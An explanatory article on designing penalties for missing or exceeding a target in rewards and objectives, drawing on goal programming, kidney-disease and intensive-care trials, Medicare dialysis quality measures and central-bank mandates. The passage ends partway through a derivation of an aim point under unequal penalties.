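# Symmetric and one-sided penalties for missing or exceeding a target in reward design

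## The shapes a target penalty can take

Many systems exist to bring a measured quantity to a chosen value, called the target or setpoint. A thermostat does this with room temperature, an insulin pump with blood glucose and, less directly, a central bank with inflation. A result below the target is an undershoot, and a result above it is an overshoot. When people run the system, they can use common sense to judge how bad each kind of miss is. An optimising or learning system needs a formula for this, so its designer has to decide whether to penalise undershoot, overshoot or both, and how steeply on each side. A two-sided penalty applies in both directions, and it is symmetric if equal errors above and below the target receive the same penalty. A one-sided penalty applies in only one direction.

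In ordinary speech, "get to 100" may mean at least 100, at most 100, exactly 100 or roughly 100, and a listener can usually guess which from the context. An optimiser uses only the formula, so the formula has to specify which is meant.

### Reward, loss and policy

A loss is a number that an optimisation procedure minimises, and a reward is one that it maximises. Changing the sign turns one into the other, so a penalty of 10 points is a loss of 10 or a reward of −10.

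Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. Traue, Book and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control*, describe the cycle for a motor. The agent, or controller, takes an action such as setting a voltage. The environment, which contains the motor and the course it should follow, moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward and an observation. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over time, because an action's effect may not show until several steps later. In this basic arrangement, the designer's goals reach the policy only through the reward, so if the reward doesn't penalize overshoot, training doesn't discourage it.

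### Eight shapes for one order

Suppose a pump must fill a 100-litre order. Its controller sets an amount to aim for, and the amount dispensed varies around that aim with a standard deviation of 4 litres. If the variation follows a bell curve, about two in three fills are within 4 litres of the aim.

Let y be the number of litres delivered. The undershoot is u = max(0, 100 − y) and the overshoot is o = max(0, y − 100). At most one of them is above zero, so their sum, u + o, is the distance from the 100-litre target. For example, a fill of 90 litres has u = 10 and o = 0. The table gives each shape as a reward, so higher is better. The band of 5 litres and the weight of 3 are illustrative.

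| Shape | Reward | 90 litres | 100 litres | 110 litres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended objective | y | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| Shortfall penalty | −u | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ceiling penalty | −o | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Capped reward | min(y, 100) | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Tolerance band, 5 litres each way | −max(0, u + o − 5) | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Symmetric absolute penalty | −(u + o) | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Symmetric squared penalty | −(u + o)² | −100 | 0 | −100 |
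| Asymmetric penalty | −(3u + o) | −30 | 0 | −10 |

The open-ended objective has no target, so delivering more always scores higher, even past the 100 litres the customer ordered. The shortfall penalty uses the order as a target but penalizes only undershoot. The ceiling penalty does the reverse and penalizes only overshoot. Used alone, it gives the best possible score to every fill from 0 to 100 litres, so a pump that never starts receives no penalty. A ceiling therefore needs another term in the reward that makes delivery worthwhile.

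The symmetric absolute penalty increases by the same amount with each further litre of error. The squared penalty weights large errors disproportionately, so an error of 10 litres is penalised a hundred times as much as an error of 1 litre, compared with ten times under the absolute penalty. Traue and colleagues offer both in their toolbox for training motor controllers, as weighted sums over the quantities the user wants the motor to track. The tolerance band ignores errors within a set range and penalises only the part beyond it, so a fill of 90 litres loses 5 points instead of 10. The asymmetric penalty applies to both shortfalls and surpluses, but it penalises a missing litre three times as much as a surplus one.

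If the pump could deliver any amount exactly and hitting the target were the only goal, the symmetric absolute, symmetric squared and asymmetric penalties would all lead to the same fill of 100 litres. The slopes affect the fill when the output is noisy or another goal competes with hitting the target.

### Capping a reward and charging for a shortfall

The capped reward and the shortfall penalty look like opposites, since one pays and the other charges. They are in fact the same shape at different heights. Below the target, min(y, 100) equals y, which is 100 − u. At the target and beyond it, u is zero and min(y, 100) equals 100, which is again 100 − u. So for every possible fill

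min(y, 100) = 100 − u,

and the capped reward exceeds the reward under the shortfall penalty by exactly 100. Adding the same constant to every outcome changes neither which outcome is best nor by how much one outcome beats another. A designer who replaces a fine for short orders with a bonus that stops at 100 litres has left the pump's problem as it was.

Neither version makes the agent avoid excess. Fills of 101 and 150 litres score the same under both, because the cap removes the reward for going over without adding a penalty. Since the output varies, aiming well above 100 even raises the average score by making short fills rarer.

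The constant can still matter in training. Traue and colleagues supply a second version of each reward with 1 added, so that perfect tracking scores 1 instead of 0, because some agents learn differently from positive and negative rewards. Their training runs also stop early if the motor breaches a safety limit, so adding a constant at every step changes the total by an amount that depends on how long the run lasts. If the agent earns −0.1 a step, a 200-step run totals −20 and a 10-step run totals −1, so the shorter run scores higher. With 1 added to each step, the totals become 180 and 9, and the longer run scores higher. The toolbox also punishes a breach by returning the lowest possible reward. The pump earns a single reward per fill, so the constant makes no difference there.

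### Two deviations, two weights

Operations researchers had worked out most of this family by the 1970s, under the name of goal programming. It began with a formula for executive salaries in a division of General Electric, which Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson (1955) developed in *Optimal Estimation of Executive Compensation by Linear Programming*. According to González-Pachón and Romero (2010), in *Goal Programming*, the formula had to satisfy conditions set in advance, including conditions on the signs of some coefficients, and classical regression could not accommodate them. The three men instead minimised the sum of absolute deviations subject to those conditions. Charnes and Cooper introduced the name "goal programming" six years later, in an appendix to a textbook. Their retrospective, *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations* (1975), dates the idea to about 1952.

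An absolute value has a kink at zero, and linear programming, the method they wanted to use, handles only straight-line objectives under straight-line constraints. Their way round this was to split the error into two variables, neither of which may be negative. For the pump, the split reads

y + n − p = 100, with n ≥ 0 and p ≥ 0,

and the task is to minimise n + p. González-Pachón and Romero define n as the under-achievement of the goal and p as its over-achievement. They are the pump's u and o under other names. The equation by itself does not force either of them to zero: a fill of 90 litres satisfies it with n = 10 and p = 0, and equally well with n = 13 and p = 3. The second pair costs 16 where the first costs 10, however, so the minimisation discards it. Charnes and Cooper note that an optimal solution must have at least one of the two at zero, which is why the straight-line problem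 gives the same answer as the one with the kink.

Once the error is in two pieces, nothing obliges the designer to price them alike. Charnes and Cooper give each piece its own non-negative weight, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

w⁻n + w⁺p.

Equal weights give the symmetric absolute penalty, and weights of 3 and 1 give the asymmetric penalty in the table. Setting w⁺ to zero removes the penalty for over-achievement and leaves a shortfall penalty, while setting w⁻ to zero leaves a ceiling penalty. In González-Pachón and Romero's procedure, the designer decides which deviations are unwanted for each goal and gives the others a weight of zero. Under-achievement is unwanted if more is better, over-achievement if less is better, and both if the goal calls for an exact value. A one-sided penalty is thus a special case of unequal weights, and a designer can move to it gradually from a symmetric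 penalty by lowering one weight to zero.

A one-sided penalty is flat past its target, so a standard model can stop at its targets even when one goal could still improve without worsening the others. González-Pachón and Romero report that this led to serious arguments against the whole approach in the 1980s, but they think the criticism was overblown because simple repairs exist. Masud and Hwang's repair adds a last priority level that maximises the deviations the decision-maker wants. That is sensible for a profit goal, but in the pump example it would bring back the open-ended objective as a tie-breaker, and the pump would fill past 100 litres as far as the tank allowed. Whether the flatness is a defect depends on whether the designer meant "at least 100, and more if nothing else gets worse" or "100, and then stop". The shortfall penalty expresses neither, so the choice among fills above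 100 depends on the rest of the objective or on chance.

### When a target stops being a target

*Explicit Solutions in Convex Goal Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1974) gives a general definition that covers every shape in the table except the open-ended one. A penalty belongs to a goal if it never increases as the outcome rises toward the goal and never decreases as the outcome rises past it. The penalty can stay flat in places, so the definition includes the one-sided shapes and the tolerance band.

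They also prove a condition that is useful to anyone who adds terms to a reward. In its simplest form it concerns a penalty made of a symmetric part and a straight-line tilt:

a|y − 100| + b(y − 100), with a ≥ 0.

Each missing litre adds a − b to the penalty, and each surplus litre adds a + b. Setting a = 2 and b = −1 gives the asymmetric penalty with weights 3 for a shortfall and 1 for a surplus. The expression remains a penalty for missing the target exactly when a ≥ |b|. When a = |b|, deviations on one side add nothing, so the penalty is one-sided. When a < |b|, the expression rewards moving away from the target in one direction.

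Suppose the pump's reward deducts 1 point for every litre of error in either direction, and somebody later adds a bonus for each litre sold. A bonus of 0.5 makes the symmetric penalty asymmetric, with a loss of 1.5 points for each missing litre and 0.5 for each surplus one. A bonus of 1 leaves a penalty only for shortfall. With a bonus of 1.5, each surplus litre adds half a point, so the best fill is the largest the pump can deliver, even though the code still contains the penalty for missing the 100-litre target. The shape of a penalty therefore depends on the whole reward, and reading the penalty term alone can mislead.

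The same scheme covers penalties with a tolerance band or additional bends. Charnes and Cooper treat a tolerance band as a "goal interval". Their example is a United States Coast Guard programme against oil spills, in which the goal was for inspectors to monitor 20 to 40 per cent of oil transfers. The slopes outside the interval reflected both the managers' preferences and how far they trusted the presumed link between monitoring and spills. Adding bends lets the penalty per unit change with distance from the target. González-Pachón and Romero regard a constant penalty per unit as a very strong assumption that suits only some decision-makers.

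### What the weights do when goals collide

A worked example in the textbook supplement *Linear Goal Programming and Its Solution Procedures* has goals of all three kinds. The fictional Dewright Company wants a long-run profit of at least $125 million, a workforce of exactly 4,000 and capital investment of less than $55 million. Management sets 5 penalty points for each $1 million of profit below the goal and 3 for each $1 million of investment above it. It sets 4 points for every 100 employees under the workforce goal and 2 for every 100 over. Surplus profit and unspent capital carry no penalty.

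No plan meets all three goals. The optimal one hits profit and investment exactly and exceeds the employment target by 833 people, for a penalty of 16⅔ points. The entire miss is on the side of the two-sided employment goal with the lower penalty. Management then has second thoughts because the expansion would probably be temporary. The company would waste the money spent training most of the new staff, and later layoffs would damage its reputation with recruits. The solver correctly applied the weights it was given, but the penalty of 2 points per 100 extra people did not account for these drawbacks.

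In the second attempt, management gives absolute priority to the investment ceiling and the upper side of the employment goal. Charnes and Cooper define such "preemptive" weights as so large that no multiple of a lower-ranking weight can match them. The lower side of the employment goal keeps its ordinary 4 points and moves to the second rank with profit. The new plan holds the workforce at 4,000 and investment at $55 million, and it falls $8.75 million short on profit. So the two sides of a target can differ in rank as well as in slope. For the pump, this would mean ruling out short fills first, and only then wasting as little as possible.

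The example was invented for teaching, but it shows the order in which a designer has to make decisions. The designer must first decide whether a surplus litre (or employee) does harm, because that determines whether the penalty needs an upper side. If it does, the designer must set the two slopes, choose the scale for measuring errors, and work out where a noisy system should aim. Only then can the designer add the formula to the reward's existing terms. The last step is to ask how the finished reward could fail, through a wrong target or an agent that produces the right number without doing the job, and to test for those failures before anyone relies on it.

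## Deciding whether exceeding the target does harm

If the pump delivers a 101st litre on the 100-litre order, the extra litre may spill, go to waste or please the customer. Four questions help a designer tell these cases apart.

1. Does the excess defeat the purpose of the quantity itself? If the customer's tank holds exactly 100 litres, the next litre ends up on the floor.
2. Does it use up resources? The supplier could have sold the surplus litre to somebody else.
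3. Does it damage another goal? A long fill may hold up the next customer.
4. Does the objective already charge for that cost?

If exceeding the target does no harm, a penalty for shortfalls is enough. If it does some harm, the objective must also penalize the excess, but that penalty can be separate from the target penalty.

### Charging once for each harm

Let h be the full harm that one surplus unit does, measured in points of reward, and let c be what the rest of the objective already deducts for that unit. The weight on overshoot, which goal programming writes as w⁺, should supply only the difference:

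w⁺ = h − c,

or zero if c is at least as large as h. Suppose a surplus litre wastes product worth 0.4 points and makes a mess that costs 0.2 points to clean up, so that h = 0.6. If the reward already deducts 0.4 points for every litre the pump draws, w⁺ should be 0.2. A designer who overlooks that deduction and sets w⁺ to 0.6 charges a full point for 0.6 points of harm. The pump will then accept a slower fill that costs 0.8 points of lost time to save a single litre, which is a bad bargain for its owner.

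Two reward terms can both discourage exceeding the target without penalizing the same harm twice. If overshooting wastes product and also makes a mess, those are separate harms, and each deserves its own penalty. Because such terms may or may not overlap, the designer has to name the harm that each one penalizes.

Deducting points for every litre also affects fills below the target. With a deduction of 0.4 points a litre and a shortfall penalty of 3 points a litre, each litre up to the hundredth still raises the pump's score by 2.6 points. If someone removes the shortfall penalty but leaves the deduction, every litre lowers the score by 0.4 points, and the pump scores highest by adding nothing.

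### Higher haemoglobin targets in kidney disease

Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts the body to produce red blood cells. Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, then falls, and the patient becomes anaemic. Erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs) are drugs that have the same effect as the hormone. Observational studies had linked haemoglobin above 12 grams per decilitre (g/dL) with fewer heart complications and deaths, which suggested that doctors should aim for that range.

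Three randomised trials tested this in patients who were not on dialysis. *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) reports CHOIR, which ran at 130 sites in the United States. *Normalization of hemoglobin level in patients with chronic kidney disease and anemia* (2006) reports CREATE and appeared in the same journal issue. *A Trial of Darbepoetin Alfa in Type 2 Diabetes and Chronic Kidney Disease* (Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues, 2009) reports TREAT, the largest of the three, which ran in 24 countries.

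| Trial | Patients | Higher target | Comparison | Patients with the main outcome, higher target v comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOIR | 1,432 | 13.5 g/dL | 11.3 g/dL | Death, heart attack, stroke or hospital stay for heart failure: 125 v 97 |
| CREATE | 603 | 13.0–15.0 g/dL | 10.5–11.5 g/dL | First cardiovascular event: 58 v 47 |
| TREAT | 4,038, all with type 2 diabetes | About 13 g/dL | Placebo, with the drug only below 9 g/dL | Death or cardiovascular event: 632 v 602 |

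In CHOIR, patients with the higher target were about a third more likely at any given time to suffer one of the listed events (hazard ratio 1.34, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.74), and their quality of life improved no more than that of the other group. The result is less certain because the trial stopped early and none of the four kinds of event differed significantly when Singh and colleagues counted it alone. Some researchers also doubted the conclusion because more of the higher-target patients had a history of high blood pressure or bypass surgery, according to *Time-updated patterns of hemoglobin and hematocrit and the risk of CKD progression*.

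The difference in cardiovascular events between the two groups in CREATE was small enough to be due to chance. More patients in the higher-target group later needed dialysis, 127 against 111, but that group reported better general health and physical function.

TREAT found little difference between the groups in its main outcome, but 101 patients on the drug had strokes, compared with 53 on placebo. Fewer patients on the drug needed a blood transfusion (297 compared with 496), and the drug modestly reduced fatigue. Pfeffer and colleagues judged that for many such patients the risk of stroke would outweigh any benefit. CHOIR had recorded only 12 strokes in each group, so most of the evidence on stroke comes from TREAT.

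These results indicate that aiming for a haemoglobin level of about 13 g/dL can damage the health that the treatment is meant to protect, while bringing modest benefits at best. The transfusions in TREAT show that too little treatment also has drawbacks. This gives some reason to penalize both falling short of the target and exceeding it, but each trial compared only two treatment plans, too few to locate where either penalty should begin.

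### Tight glucose control in intensive care

Blood glucose often rises in critically ill patients. Doctors lower it with insulin, so exceeding the target here means lowering it too far. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* traces the enthusiasm for tight control to a 2001 trial of 1,548 patients in one surgical intensive care unit, where a target of 80 to 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), roughly the range of a healthy person, reduced deaths. Many professional organisations then recommended tight control, and *Quantity Over Quality* notes that an American programme for improving surgical care adopted strict glucose control as a quality measure.

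A much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, then reached the opposite result. In *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 6,104 patients at 42 hospitals to an intensive target of 81 to 108 mg/dL or a conventional target of 180 mg/dL or less. The conventional target worked as a ceiling, since staff gave insulin only when glucose exceeded 180, then cut the dose and stopped it once glucose fell below 144.

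Within 90 days, 27.5 per cent of the intensive group and 24.9 per cent of the conventional group had died, or about one extra death for every 38 patients treated intensively. Severe hypoglycaemia, a reading of 40 mg/dL or less, occurred in 6.8 per cent of the intensive group and 0.5 per cent of the conventional group. The confidence interval for the difference in deaths comes close to zero, but according to *Is intensive glucose control bad for critically ill patients*, none of the other large trials reproduced the survival benefit of intensive control reported in 2001, and all found more hypoglycaemia.

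CREATE's higher target was also a normal range for healthy people. Neither trial gives a designer reason to assume that a normal reading is a safe default for patients who need heavy treatment to reach it.

### Harm from the level and harm from the treatment

A trial that assigns a target changes more than the average reading. In NICE-SUGAR, average glucose was 115 mg/dL in the intensive group and 144 in the conventional group. But 97 per cent of the intensive group also received insulin, against 69 per cent of the conventional group, and the average daily dose was 50 units against 17. The American College of Cardiology's *Normoglycemia in Intensive Care Evaluation–Survival Using Glucose Algorithm Regulation* (2013) lists the lower average, the insulin itself and the episodes of severe hypoglycaemia as possible but unresolved causes of the extra deaths.

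A later analysis of the same patients suggests that low blood glucose may have contributed to the deaths. *Dysglycemia in the critically ill patient* reports that 23.5 per cent of those without hypoglycaemia died, compared with 28.5 per cent after moderate episodes and 35.4 per cent after severe ones. But sepsis, kidney injury and liver failure all make hypoglycaemia more likely and can also be fatal, so some of the patients with low readings would have died under either target.

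The haemoglobin trials have the same ambiguity. In CHOIR, patients in the higher-target group received an average of 11,215 units of the drug a week, nearly twice the 6,276 units in the lower group, but their average haemoglobin reached only 12.6 g/dL, well short of the 13.5 target. *Anemia in Chronic Kidney Disease* leaves open whether the added risk comes from larger doses or from patients' inflammation. Pfeffer and colleagues cite another trial, in which 16.4 per cent of patients given erythropoietin soon after a stroke died, compared with 9.0 per cent of those on placebo. That raises suspicion that the drug itself does harm, although these were different patients, treated in an emergency.

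Separating these causes could also explain why doctors drew the wrong conclusion from the observational studies. A person whose haemoglobin is 13 without any drug may well be healthier than one at 11, but raising the second person's level to 13 with a large dose doesn't make the two alike.

The cause of the harm determines what a penalty should measure. If a high reading does the damage, the designer should penalize the reading. If the drug does it, penalizing the dose is more accurate, because two patients at 12.5 g/dL may need very different amounts. If brief extremes do it, the designer should penalize each extreme reading, because a penalty on the average would miss them. That penalty may have to be steeper on one side of the target, as in the blood-glucose risk formula. A designer who penalizes both the reading and the dose without knowing which one does harm may count the same harm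 twice.

### How Medicare scored low and high haemoglobin

Medicare, the American federal insurance programme, pays for much of the country's dialysis. In 2012 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began cutting payments to clinics with low quality scores. Two of the three quality measures concerned anaemia, and CMS (2010) designed them to assess whether clinics kept patients' haemoglobin in an acceptable range. One measured the share of patients below 10 g/dL and the other the share above 12 g/dL. Together they formed a tolerance band with a fixed penalty for each patient outside it, so a patient at 9.9 g/dL counted as much as one at 7 g/dL.

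The measure for high haemoglobin applied only to months in which a patient received an ESA, so a patient whose haemoglobin exceeded 12 without the drug did not count against the clinic. This was a sensible compromise, since nobody knew whether the high haemoglobin or the drug caused the harm.

The measures for low and high haemoglobin had unequal weights. In CMS's *PY 2012 Program Details* (2013), the low measure makes up 50 per cent of a clinic's score, while the high measure and a measure of how well dialysis cleans the blood make up 25 per cent each. A clinic could earn 10 points on each measure and lost 2 for every percentage point by which it missed the standard. *Early winners and losers in dialysis center pay-for-performance* gives the maximum total as 30 and reports that clinics below 26 lost between 0.5 and 2 per cent of their payments. By these rules, a clinic that missed only the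 low haemoglobin standard, by 2 percentage points, scored 24 and lost part of its payments. If it missed only the high haemoglobin standard by the same amount, it scored 27 and received full payment.

In November 2011, CMS announced that for 2013 payments it would retire the low measure, which had more weight than the high measure, and weight the two remaining measures equally (CMS, 2011). This raised the high measure's share of the score from 25 to 50 per cent.

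CMS's *Medicare Program End-Stage Renal Disease Prospective Payment System and Quality Incentive Program* (2011) gives the reasons. Studies had linked the use of ESAs to reach haemoglobin targets above 12 g/dL with heart attacks, strokes, blood clots and deaths. CMS could not identify a minimum level that was safe for every patient on the drugs, or any study that established a level for avoiding transfusions or improving quality of life. In June 2011 the Food and Drug Administration had also approved a new label with instructions to reduce or interrupt the dose when haemoglobin approached or exceeded 11 g/dL. Some commenters wanted CMS to lower its ceiling to match. CMS answered that the label concerned the level doctors aim for, whereas its measure recorded the level patients reached. Haemoglobin varies unpredictably, so some patients will exceed any target despite careful treatment, and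 a ceiling of 12 g/dL allowed for that.

CHOIR, CREATE and TREAT excluded people on dialysis, the only patients the programme covered, so their evidence for a ceiling in dialysis clinics was indirect. Singh and colleagues mention an earlier trial in dialysis patients with heart disease, which found more deaths and heart attacks at the higher target, but the difference was not statistically significant.

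### What the payment system already charged for

Before 2011, clinics billed Medicare separately for ESAs, so a larger dose brought in more money. In January 2011, Medicare began making a fixed payment per treatment that also covered the drugs, so every dose came out of the clinic's own budget. *Comparison of methodologies to define hemodialysis patients hyporesponsive to epoetin* describes this as a reversal of the earlier incentive to use higher doses.

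Commenters on the rule warned that without a floor on haemoglobin, the fixed payment would reward clinics for using less of the drug and drive haemoglobin down. The pump that is penalised for every litre it pumps has the same incentive to do too little once its shortfall penalty is removed. The measure of high haemoglobin and the drug's price both discouraged large doses, and no measure of anaemia remained to discourage small ones, although doctors still had a professional duty to treat it.

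Another commenter came close to applying the double-counting test to the ceiling, arguing that CMS could reasonably give the measure less weight because practice had already changed in response to worries about high haemoglobin and high doses. The argument had some merit, since the fixed payment was itself partly a response to evidence that high doses might be harmful, according to *Early winners and losers in dialysis center pay-for-performance*. CMS refused because the outcomes were so serious. That reason concerns h, the size of the harm, and did not address the commenter's point about c, the part of that harm which other pressures already covered.

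Commenters suggested keeping some protection against low haemoglobin by lowering the floor to 9 or 8 g/dL, reducing its weight, or measuring transfusions instead. CMS replied that it had no evidence for any particular floor, and that even a measure with zero weight might look scientifically valid to patients. Uncertainty about where harm begins is a fair objection to a sharp threshold, but it does not show that low haemoglobin is harmless. TREAT had already found more transfusions among patients who received less of the drug. A penalty for transfusions would have covered that harm without requiring anyone to find the right haemoglobin level. CMS said it would monitor outcomes and develop further measures. Its *PY 2013 Program Details* advised clinics to use the lowest dose that would minimise the need for transfusions, but clinics were not scored on whether they did so.

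### Drug use and transfusions after the change

Dialysis Patient Citizens (2013), a patient group, told Medicare that the share of ESA-treated patients with haemoglobin below 10 g/dL had risen from 9 per cent in August 2010 to 20 per cent in August 2012. It asked for a new minimum haemoglobin level or another measure, such as transfusion rates.

One study in the review *Payment systems for dialysis and their effects* found that ESA use and haemoglobin fell substantially in the United States between 2010 and 2013, but not in the comparison countries. Another found that transfusions increased and shifted towards emergency departments and observation stays. Clinics did not have to pay for these transfusions. *Validation of Algorithms Used to Identify Red Blood Cell Transfusion Related Admissions* explains that Medicare continued to pay for blood separately, so a clinic that saved money on ESAs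 could pass the consequences to a hospital.

It is hard to say how much of this came from dropping the floor, because three American changes came within months of one another. The fixed payment began in January 2011 and the new drug label followed in June. In July, CMS proposed to retire the low measure, with 2013 payments to be based on care given throughout 2011. Publication of the trials alone is an unlikely explanation, because doctors in other countries could read them too. *Erythropoiesis-stimulating agent dosing, haemoglobin and ferritin levels in UK haemodialysis patients 2005–13* recounts, for instance, that guideline bodies in Britain lowered the target to 10–12 g/dL.

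Most of the studies counted transfusions for bleeding and surgery too, so their figures cannot show how many patients needed blood because of undertreated anaemia. Some of the fall in drug use was probably welcome, since one study in the review found reductions among patients who may not have benefited from the drugs. Still, the changes went in the direction that commenters had warned CMS about before it settled the rule.

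### Employment above its maximum

The double-counting test gives a clearer answer in monetary policy. Congress has told the US Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and the Fed interprets stable prices as 2 per cent inflation over the longer run. Until 2020, the Fed wrote in its strategy statement of limiting "deviations" of employment from its maximum, but that year it changed the word to "shortfalls".

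The Fed publishes no formula for weighing its goals, but a common textbook form shows the difference. Let π be inflation, e employment, e* its maximum and λ the weight on employment. A two-sided objective minimises

(π − 2)² + λ(e − e*)²,

while an objective that responds only to shortfalls minimises

(π − 2)² + λ[max(0, e* − e)]².

A central bank following the first formula would try to reduce employment that exceeded e* even when inflation was at 2 per cent, whereas one following the second would leave employment alone.

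Few people would count an extra job as a harm in itself. Economists worry about very high employment mainly because it may push up wages and prices, which the inflation term already penalizes. If the employment term penalizes this too, the objective counts the same harm twice. This argument alone can support the 2020 wording.

Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, gave another reason in *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review* (2025). Nobody can measure maximum employment directly, and real-time estimates of it are highly uncertain. In the later years of the recovery from the 2008 financial crisis, employment stayed above mainstream estimates of its sustainable level for an extended period while inflation stayed below 2 per cent. Correcting every deviation would have put people out of work to fit an estimate that was probably wrong.

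Interest rates affect prices with a lag, so a central bank that waits for inflation to appear will respond late. If its inflation term covers forecast inflation, that term can already account for an overly tight labour market. If the term covers only current inflation, a penalty on high employment gives the bank a reason to act earlier, and removing it would delay the response. So c, the existing penalty, counts only if it affects the decision in time. Powell said that the word "shortfalls" had never been a promise to give up acting in advance or to ignore a tight labour market.

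In August 2025, the Fed removed the word "shortfalls" but did not restore "deviations". Its *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* says that employment may at times exceed current estimates of its maximum without necessarily creating risks to price stability. When the employment and inflation goals conflict, the Fed will consider how far it is from each. It therefore treats high employment as a possible sign of coming inflation but does not automatically penalize it, which is close to what Powell says the 2020 wording meant.

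### A symmetric target for inflation in Europe

The European Central Bank moved towards symmetry at almost the same time. Since 2003 it had aimed for inflation "below, but close to, 2%". The bank did not specify how far below, and the wording made 2 per cent look like a ceiling. Inflation of 2.2 per cent was plainly too high, but it was unclear whether 1.6 per cent was too low. In July 2021 the bank adopted a target of 2 per cent over the medium term and said it considered inflation above and below the target equally undesirable.

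Inflation below the target also does harm, which a ceiling does not penalize. Powell describes how this happens in the United States. When interest rates are already near zero, a central bank has little room to cut them. If a weak economy then lowers inflation and people expect it to stay low, the real cost of borrowing rises. That weakens the economy further and lowers inflation again. The European target has no second term to account for this harm, so the penalty on inflation must also apply below the target.

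### Whether the wording affected inflation

Inflation surged in 2021 and 2022, soon after both revisions, and in the United States it reached its highest rate in 40 years. Critics of the Fed's 2020 statement argue that its asymmetries held back the response. Besides using the word "shortfalls", the Fed promised to make up for low inflation by probably aiming moderately above 2 per cent for some time after a long spell below it. It made no matching promise for spells of high inflation. In September 2020 the Fed added that it would keep rates near zero until employment reached its maximum and inflation was on course to exceed 2 per cent moderately. It did not raise rates until March 2022. The blog post *The FOMC's new policy strategy statement is an improvement* (2025) lists both asymmetries among the problems with the 2020 framework and welcomes their removal.

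Powell attributes the delay to a forecasting error. Through the end of 2021, the Fed, like most other central banks and private analysts, expected inflation to subside fairly quickly without a sharp rise in rates. He says the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot was irrelevant because the inflation was neither deliberate nor moderate. He concedes that the 2020 statement may have complicated the Fed's communications about high inflation. Employ America (2025), a policy group, credits the word "shortfalls" with helping the economy recover rapidly from the 2020 recession. Both have an interest in how the policy is judged, since Powell led the Fed throughout and Employ America had urged it to keep the word.

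The choice of word could have had only a limited effect, because the two formulas differ only when employment is above its maximum. American unemployment was above 6 per cent at the start of 2021 and did not fall below 4 per cent until December, so for most of that year both formulas would have treated employment as too low. A committee that looked ahead might still have acted sooner under "deviations", because it would have expected a penalty for an overheated labour market in 2022.

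Euro area inflation passed 10 per cent in late 2022 under a symmetric target with no clause about employment shortfalls, so a surge of that size did not require the Fed's wording. The comparison is rough, because energy prices played a larger part in Europe after Russia invaded Ukraine, and it cannot show how much the wording added to inflation in the United States. The 2020 framework plausibly delayed the first rate rise by some months, and its promise to let inflation run above 2 per cent probably mattered more than the word "shortfalls". There is much less reason to think that either caused the surge.

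## Choosing the slopes, the scale and the point to aim at

Once a designer knows which misses do harm, they have to put numbers on the penalty. Because the pump's fills vary, those numbers help determine where it should aim. The aim point is the average fill that minimizes the expected penalty, which is the penalty averaged over many fills. It can differ from the target, because a controller may allow more misses on the lightly penalized side to avoid some on the heavily penalized side.

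Let m be the pump's average fill, so its bias is m − 100. The standard deviation of the fills, σ, is 4 litres whatever the value of m, and in most of the examples the fills follow a bell curve.

### Bias and variance under a squared penalty

The error of a single fill has two parts:

y − 100 = (y − m) + (m − 100).

The part in the first bracket is chance, and the part in the second is the bias, which is the same for every fill. Squaring the sum gives

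(y − m)² + 2(y − m)(m − 100) + (m − 100)².

Over many fills, y − m averages zero, so the middle term vanishes. The average of (y − m)² is the variance, σ². If the penalty is k(y − 100)², the expected loss is therefore

k[(m − 100)² + σ²].

Since m does not affect σ², the best average is 100.

The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi brought this formula into factory quality control. *Off-Line Quality Control, Parameter Design and The Taguchi Method*, a companion page to a textbook, gives his rule for k. The designer finds the distance Δ from the target at which a product needs repair or replacement, and the cost A of that repair. The penalty at Δ must equal A, so k = A/Δ². If missing the target by 10 litres carries a penalty of 50 points, k is 50/10² = 0.5, and a pump with no bias has an expected loss of 0.5 × 16 = 8.

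Companies usually know most about losses at the tolerance limit, because that is where customers complain, according to Maghsoodloo, Ozdemir and colleagues in *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering*. In their example, a 5-ohm resistor causes a loss of $0.30 when it is 0.1 ohm off target, which makes k $30 per squared ohm. The loss at the limit therefore determines the whole curve. For the pump, this method implies a loss of 12.5 points for a 5-litre miss, even if nobody has checked the loss at that distance. Maghsoodloo and colleagues also want A to include every loss to society, from repairs to environmental damage, but A should still leave out any loss that the reward already penalises.

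The expected loss is 8 even though the pump's average is exactly on target. Moving the average in either direction adds to the loss, so only a lower variance can reduce it. A standard deviation of 2 litres would cut the loss to 2. A pump that averages 3 litres too much but has a standard deviation of 2 loses 0.5 × (9 + 4) = 6.5, which is still less than the 8 lost by the unbiased but less steady pump. Maghsoodloo and colleagues advise engineers to reduce the variance first and then bring the average to the target. That order makes sense when correcting the average only takes a change of setting. An agent trained on this penalty may also fill more slowly to make its fills steadier, even if its average is already right.

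The absolute penalty has the same aim point as the squared one here only because the bell curve is symmetric. Cressie (2022) notes in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* that, in general, squared loss leads to the mean and absolute loss to the median. Suppose a sticky valve leaves one fill in ten 10 litres below the setting, while the other nine match it. At a setting of 100, the average fill is 99 litres, the average absolute error is 1 and the average squared error is 10. Raising the setting to 101 brings the average fill to 100 and the average squared error down to 9. But the average absolute error rises to 1.8, because nine fills in ten are now a litre too large. The best average fill under an absolute penalty is therefore 99 litres, even though the penalty is symmetric.

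### Unequal slopes and the newsvendor rule

Now suppose that each missing litre costs 3 points and each surplus litre costs 1. Let p be the probability that a fill falls short. If the controller raises the average by a small amount d, it saves 3d on a short fill and loses d on any other. The change is worthwhile as long as 3p is greater than 1 − p, so the controller should stop when

3p = 1 − p, or p = 0.25.

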